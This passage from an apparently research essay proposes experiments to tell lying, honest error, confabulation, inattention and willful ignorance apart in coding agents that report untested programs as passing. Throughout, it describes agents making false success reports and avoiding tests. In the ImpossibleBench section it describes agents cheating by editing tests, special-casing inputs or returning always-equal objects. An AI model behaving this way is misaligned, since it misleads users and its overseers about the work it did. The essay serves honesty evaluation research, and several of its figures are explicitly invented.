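| Account | Answer to a neutral question just before the report | Internal signal of failure | Later choices | Response to a plain reminder to test | Testing as doubt grows |
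|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Fails | Present and used | Doesn't rely on the program | Avoids the test or hides the result | No clear change |
| Honest error | Passes | Weak or absent | Builds on the program | Tests | Rises |
| Confabulation | Passes, perhaps citing a run | Weak or suppressed | Acts as if the tests had passed | May reply that it has already tested | No change |
| Indifference | Unsteady, or what the question suggests | May be present, with no effect on the report | No clear pattern | Probably tests | No change |
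| Motivated inattention | Unsteady, or passes | May be present but unused | No change until something prompts a look | Tests | Little change |
| Willful ignorance | Doubtful | Present but inconclusive | Leaves the suspect code alone | Finds a reason not to test | Falls |

No single column identifies an account. A reminder would make both an honest agent and an inattentive one run the tests, and a liar and a willfully ignorant agent may both avoid them. A test whose result only the agent sees could help distinguish the liar from the willfully ignorant agent. The liar would have little reason to avoid it, but the willfully ignorant agent would still do so. This works only if the agent believes the test is private.

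#### Steady answers

The first column requires answers that don't depend on how the researchers ask. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* how hard that is for code. They had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a fresh agent built on the same model to review each solution and estimate the chance it was correct. The reviewing agent could read the project but not run anything. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77 percent, but only 22 percent of its solutions worked.

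The researchers then told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. One solution's estimate fell from 85 to 25 percent because the reviewer noticed that another part of the program would drop the new data. Across all three models, the share of failing solutions given estimates of at least 70 percent fell from 72 to 45 percent. A study that used only the ordinary question would therefore classify many more false reports as honest errors than one that told reviewers to look for bugs first.

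Finding faults doesn't account for the whole drop in estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction to look for bugs lowered estimates by about the same amount for working and failing solutions. For the other two models, it lowered them more for failing solutions, though these differences could be due to chance. Researchers should ask both ways and call an answer steady only if it stays the same. If asking for bugs changes the answer from "passes" to "fails", the agent was able to find the fault but may not have found it before being asked.

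#### Signals without matching actions

The probe and choice columns may also disagree with each other. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents moving through simple grid worlds reported, what probes found in their hidden states, and what they did. The hidden states often represented relevant information more reliably than the agents' behavior reflected it. A coding agent could likewise represent a fault in a program and still build on that program. Its choices would then suggest an honest error, while a probe would suggest that it had information about the fault. Neither result should automatically override the other. Information that never affects what an agent does is weak evidence of belief, and a probe may be detecting only the difficulty of the task.

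### Does doubt lead to more testing or less?

The last column shows the sharpest contrast, because an honest agent that suspects a fault has a reason to run the tests, while a willfully ignorant agent has a reason not to.

Let $q$ be the agent's estimate of the chance that its program fails, $c$ the cost of running the tests and $L$ the cost to the user of a false report of success. Reporting success without testing has an expected cost of $qL$. If the tests are reliable and the agent reports their result honestly, testing costs $c$. An honest agent that would otherwise report success should therefore test when

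$$q > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If the tests take one minute and a false report wastes 30 minutes, the agent should test whenever it puts the chance of failure above about 3 percent. If the tests take ten minutes, the threshold rises to 33 percent. An agent that is nearly certain of failure doesn't need the test, but it should repair the program or report the fault. So researchers should count how often an agent reports success without testing, not just how often it skips the tests. An honest agent should make fewer of these untested reports as its doubt grows.

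Engineers can build this kind of rule into an agent. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that keeps updating an estimate of whether a program is correct, and uses it to select whether to gather more evidence, revise the program, verify it or stop. The controller helped most when verification was resource-intensive and the lighter checks were informative but imperfect.

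Other agents may test out of habit. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, tasks that required reading data files in an unknown format. It could test its assumptions about the format before running its code, but each test and each run reduced its reward. The model always tested before its first run, whatever the relative sizes of these penalties, and reinforcement learning didn't change this. Once the researchers told it how likely each format was, it sometimes ran its code first and adjusted to the penalties.

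If an agent always runs tests, or never does, researchers can't link its testing to doubt, even if it has doubts. They would have to make the tests take enough time or compute that the agent runs them only sometimes.

#### An experiment with hints and incentives

An experiment could keep the task and the program the same and vary only what the agent has reason to suspect. Researchers could copy a session just before the final report and add a reviewer's comment to each copy. The comment would say that the loop may start in the wrong place in half of the copies, and make a harmless remark about variable names in the rest. Comparing hard tasks with easy ones would not be enough, because training could teach an agent to skip tests on hard tasks even when it suspects nothing about the particular program.

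They would also vary what a bad result means for the agent. In some copies, the instructions would say that a failed test ends the task with a score of zero. In others, a failed test would have no effect on the score. Here are invented figures for the share of sessions in which each kind of agent runs the tests:

| Kind of agent | Bad result costs nothing: harmless comment → hint of a fault | Bad result costs the score: harmless comment → hint of a fault |
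|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% → 80% | 50% → 80% |
| Willfully ignorant | 50% → 80% | 50% → 30% |
| Motivated inattention | 50% → 50% | 30% → 30% |

The willfully ignorant agent tests less after the hint only when finding a fault would be unwelcome. The inattentive agent doesn't pick up on the hint, so the incentive lowers its testing with or without one. In practice, a hint might draw the inattentive agent's attention to the tests, which would make its results look more like the honest agent's.

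If the agent tests less after the hint, but only in sessions where failure is penalized, that would be good evidence that it is avoiding bad news. Finding no such drop would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because the agent may have learned to avoid bad news from rewards in training, and a score in the prompt may not change that habit.

#### What a reminder can show

An example of a plain reminder is "The tests for this project run with one command." It doesn't give an order or hint at a fault. If the agent had overlooked the tests, it should now run them. A willfully ignorant agent was already aware that it could run them, so the reminder should affect its behavior less.

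The reminder should be mild, because defaults strongly affect whether people look at information. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Grossman (2014) found that 45 percent of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to become informed, but only 3 percent did when they had to click to remain ignorant. Some of the people who were informed by default would probably have stayed ignorant if that had been the default. An agent that tests after a forceful reminder may likewise have been avoiding the result before, so testing after a reminder is less informative than failing to test after one.

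A related check is to vary how long the agent may reason. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions in agents' working environments and found that agents often discovered them without using them. Agents with a larger reasoning budget used the solutions more often, which would be unexpected if they had been deliberately rejecting them. A language model's search of the transcripts for signs of suspicion confirmed that the agents had mostly failed to register the solutions as relevant. If longer reasoning made a coding agent run its tests more often, that would likewise favor inattention over avoidance. But longer reasoning could also give an honest agent time to develop a doubt, so the hint experiment would still be necessary.

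#### Removing one motive at a time

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, used a design that researchers could adapt for agents. Each participant made decisions in three settings:

- Dividing money between themselves and a charity. Ignorance could serve as an excuse for selfishness.
- Dividing money between two charities. Selfishness was no longer a motive, but the choice still involved a difficult tradeoff.
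- Choosing between options for two charities when one option was plainly better. The remaining explanation was inattention.

In the first setting, 22.5 percent of participants didn't look at the hidden information. Of those, about 41 percent looked in both other settings, which fits a self-serving motive. 33 percent ignored the information in all three settings, which fits inattention, and 19 percent ignored it only where there was a tradeoff. Some of the apparently self-serving group chose selfishly even with full information, so they may have had no use for it. Without them, the share whose behavior fits using ignorance as an excuse falls to 21 percent.

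Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, reached a similar conclusion with 6,421 participants. They added control conditions in which ignorance could not protect a person's image, and found that image concerns explained substantially less avoidance than one might expect. If we judged agents only by the tests they skipped, we would probably overestimate their willful ignorance too.

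For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to replay the same session first with a bad result that has serious consequences, then with a harmless one, and finally with a test that uses no extra resources and takes no extra step to choose. An agent that skips the test in all three is probably inattentive or following a habit. Researchers can restart an agent from the same state each time, whereas Pesch and colleagues had to question people over several days. But each new setting can give the agent new motives, and the agent may recognize that an artificial setting is an evaluation.

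### Tasks that cannot succeed

False unrun reports may be too rare to study easily in ordinary work. In Parikh's tests, most agents never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut in 12 attempts. If one session in 50 contained a false unrun report, collecting 60 of them would take about 3,000 sessions. Researchers can get more failures per session by giving agents tasks on which failure is certain.

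Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made existing programming tasks impossible by changing their tests. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicts an existing one. Applied to the running example, the tests might be:

```python
assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12
assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 13
```

In the conflicting tasks, two tests contradict each other, so no ordinary program can pass both. Agents were told to follow the written description of the task and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed had cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the conflicting tasks from real software projects. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote programs that checked for the test input or returned an object that counts as equal to anything.

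These results are from 2025 models and concern cheating, not false reports. If an agent cheats to make the tests pass and then writes "all tests pass", its statement is true but misleading. To measure how often agents report success without running the tests, researchers would have to make the tests read-only and count the sessions in which this happens.

Conflicting tests would be especially useful for studying belief, because an agent can find out that its program can't pass by comparing two lines, without tracing the program. If the transcript shows that the agent read both lines, the program's complexity would hardly explain a failure to notice the conflict. The agent could still have failed to compare them, so the fact that its program was certain to fail doesn't prove that the agent believed it would.

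The benchmark's other version changes the expected result of a single test, for example from 12 to 13. This version is less useful here because an agent that wrote a correct program would have good reason to expect it to pass the test, and would be honestly mistaken unless it checked the expected value.

Each impossible task also needs a possible version that differs only in having the contradictory line removed. If an agent claims success without testing equally often on both, its claims don't depend on whether success is possible, which fits indifference or inattention better than lying. If it skips the tests more often on the impossible version, it has probably noticed something and may be avoiding the result. If it instead tests more or warns the user more often on that version, that would suggest it noticed and acted honestly.

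Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and flag the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49 to 12 percent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 could evidently recognize many of the contradictions and would report them when it had an accepted way to do so. But the instruction told agents to use the flag when they found errors in the task, so it may also have led them to look for errors. The test therefore has the same weakness as MASK's belief questions.

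### A worked classification

In an invented example, researchers collect 60 false reports about programs that the model never ran and that fail their tests. For each report, they copy the session as it stood just before the report and ask the copies several times whether the program will pass. The copies consistently predict failure in 12 cases and success in 30, and give no consistent answer in the other 18.

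| Answers from the copies | Reports | Lie if the speaker must believe the claim false? | Lie if it is enough not to believe the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady prediction of failure | 12 | Possibly | Possibly |
| Steady prediction of success | 30 | No | No |
| No steady answer | 18 | No | Possibly |
| **Most that could be lies** | **60** | **12 (20%)** | **30 (50%)** |

The two definitions give very different results for the same reports from the same agent. The whole difference comes from the 18 cases without a steady answer.

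The numbers are upper limits if the copies answer sincerely. Some of the 12 may have found the fault only because of the question, and a lie may require an intention to deceive. Some of the 18 may have had a weak belief in success that the questions did not reveal. If the copies also hide faults from the researchers, the true number of lies could be higher.

The numbers also concern only the behavior claim. The run claim may be a lie whichever row the report falls in.

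Guessing can also distort the rows. Suppose the researchers asked three times, and every agent without a view answered "passes" or "fails" at random. A quarter of these agents would give three matching answers by chance. The 18 unsteady cases would then be three quarters of the 24 cases without a view, and the other six would be split evenly between the two steady rows. After correcting for this, 9 reports come with a real prediction of failure and 24 with no view. The upper limits on lies become 9 (15 percent) under the believed-false definition and 33 (55 percent) under the not-believed-true definition.

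#### Why "no belief" needs its own number

A single honesty score would hide most of this. If researchers follow MASK and count every report as honest unless the agent believed it was false, the agent scores 80 percent, although all 60 reports are false. If they leave out the 18 unsteady cases, the lying rate rises from 20 to 29 percent, because 12 of the remaining 42 reports are possible lies. If they count the unsteady cases as lies, the rate is 50 percent. Readers can't compare two studies unless they know how each one treated the unsteady cases.

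A combined score could also make the wrong change look like an improvement. Suppose developers retrain the agent, and its copies now give unsteady answers in 10 of the 12 cases where they had steadily predicted failure. On the believed-false definition, possible lies fall from 12 to 2, or from 20 to about 3 percent of false reports. Yet the agent still makes 60 false reports, and it has become worse at recognizing its own faults. Counting "no belief" as a separate category would show that those cases rose from 18 to 28.

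Researchers can also use the separate number to identify which cases need further experiments. They could replay the 18 unsteady sessions with the mild reminder, and again with a hint of a fault in a setting where a bad result would be harmful. If the agent usually ran the tests after the reminder, inattention would be a reasonable explanation. If the hint made it test less, the agent was probably concealing a suspicion in some of the unsteady answers.
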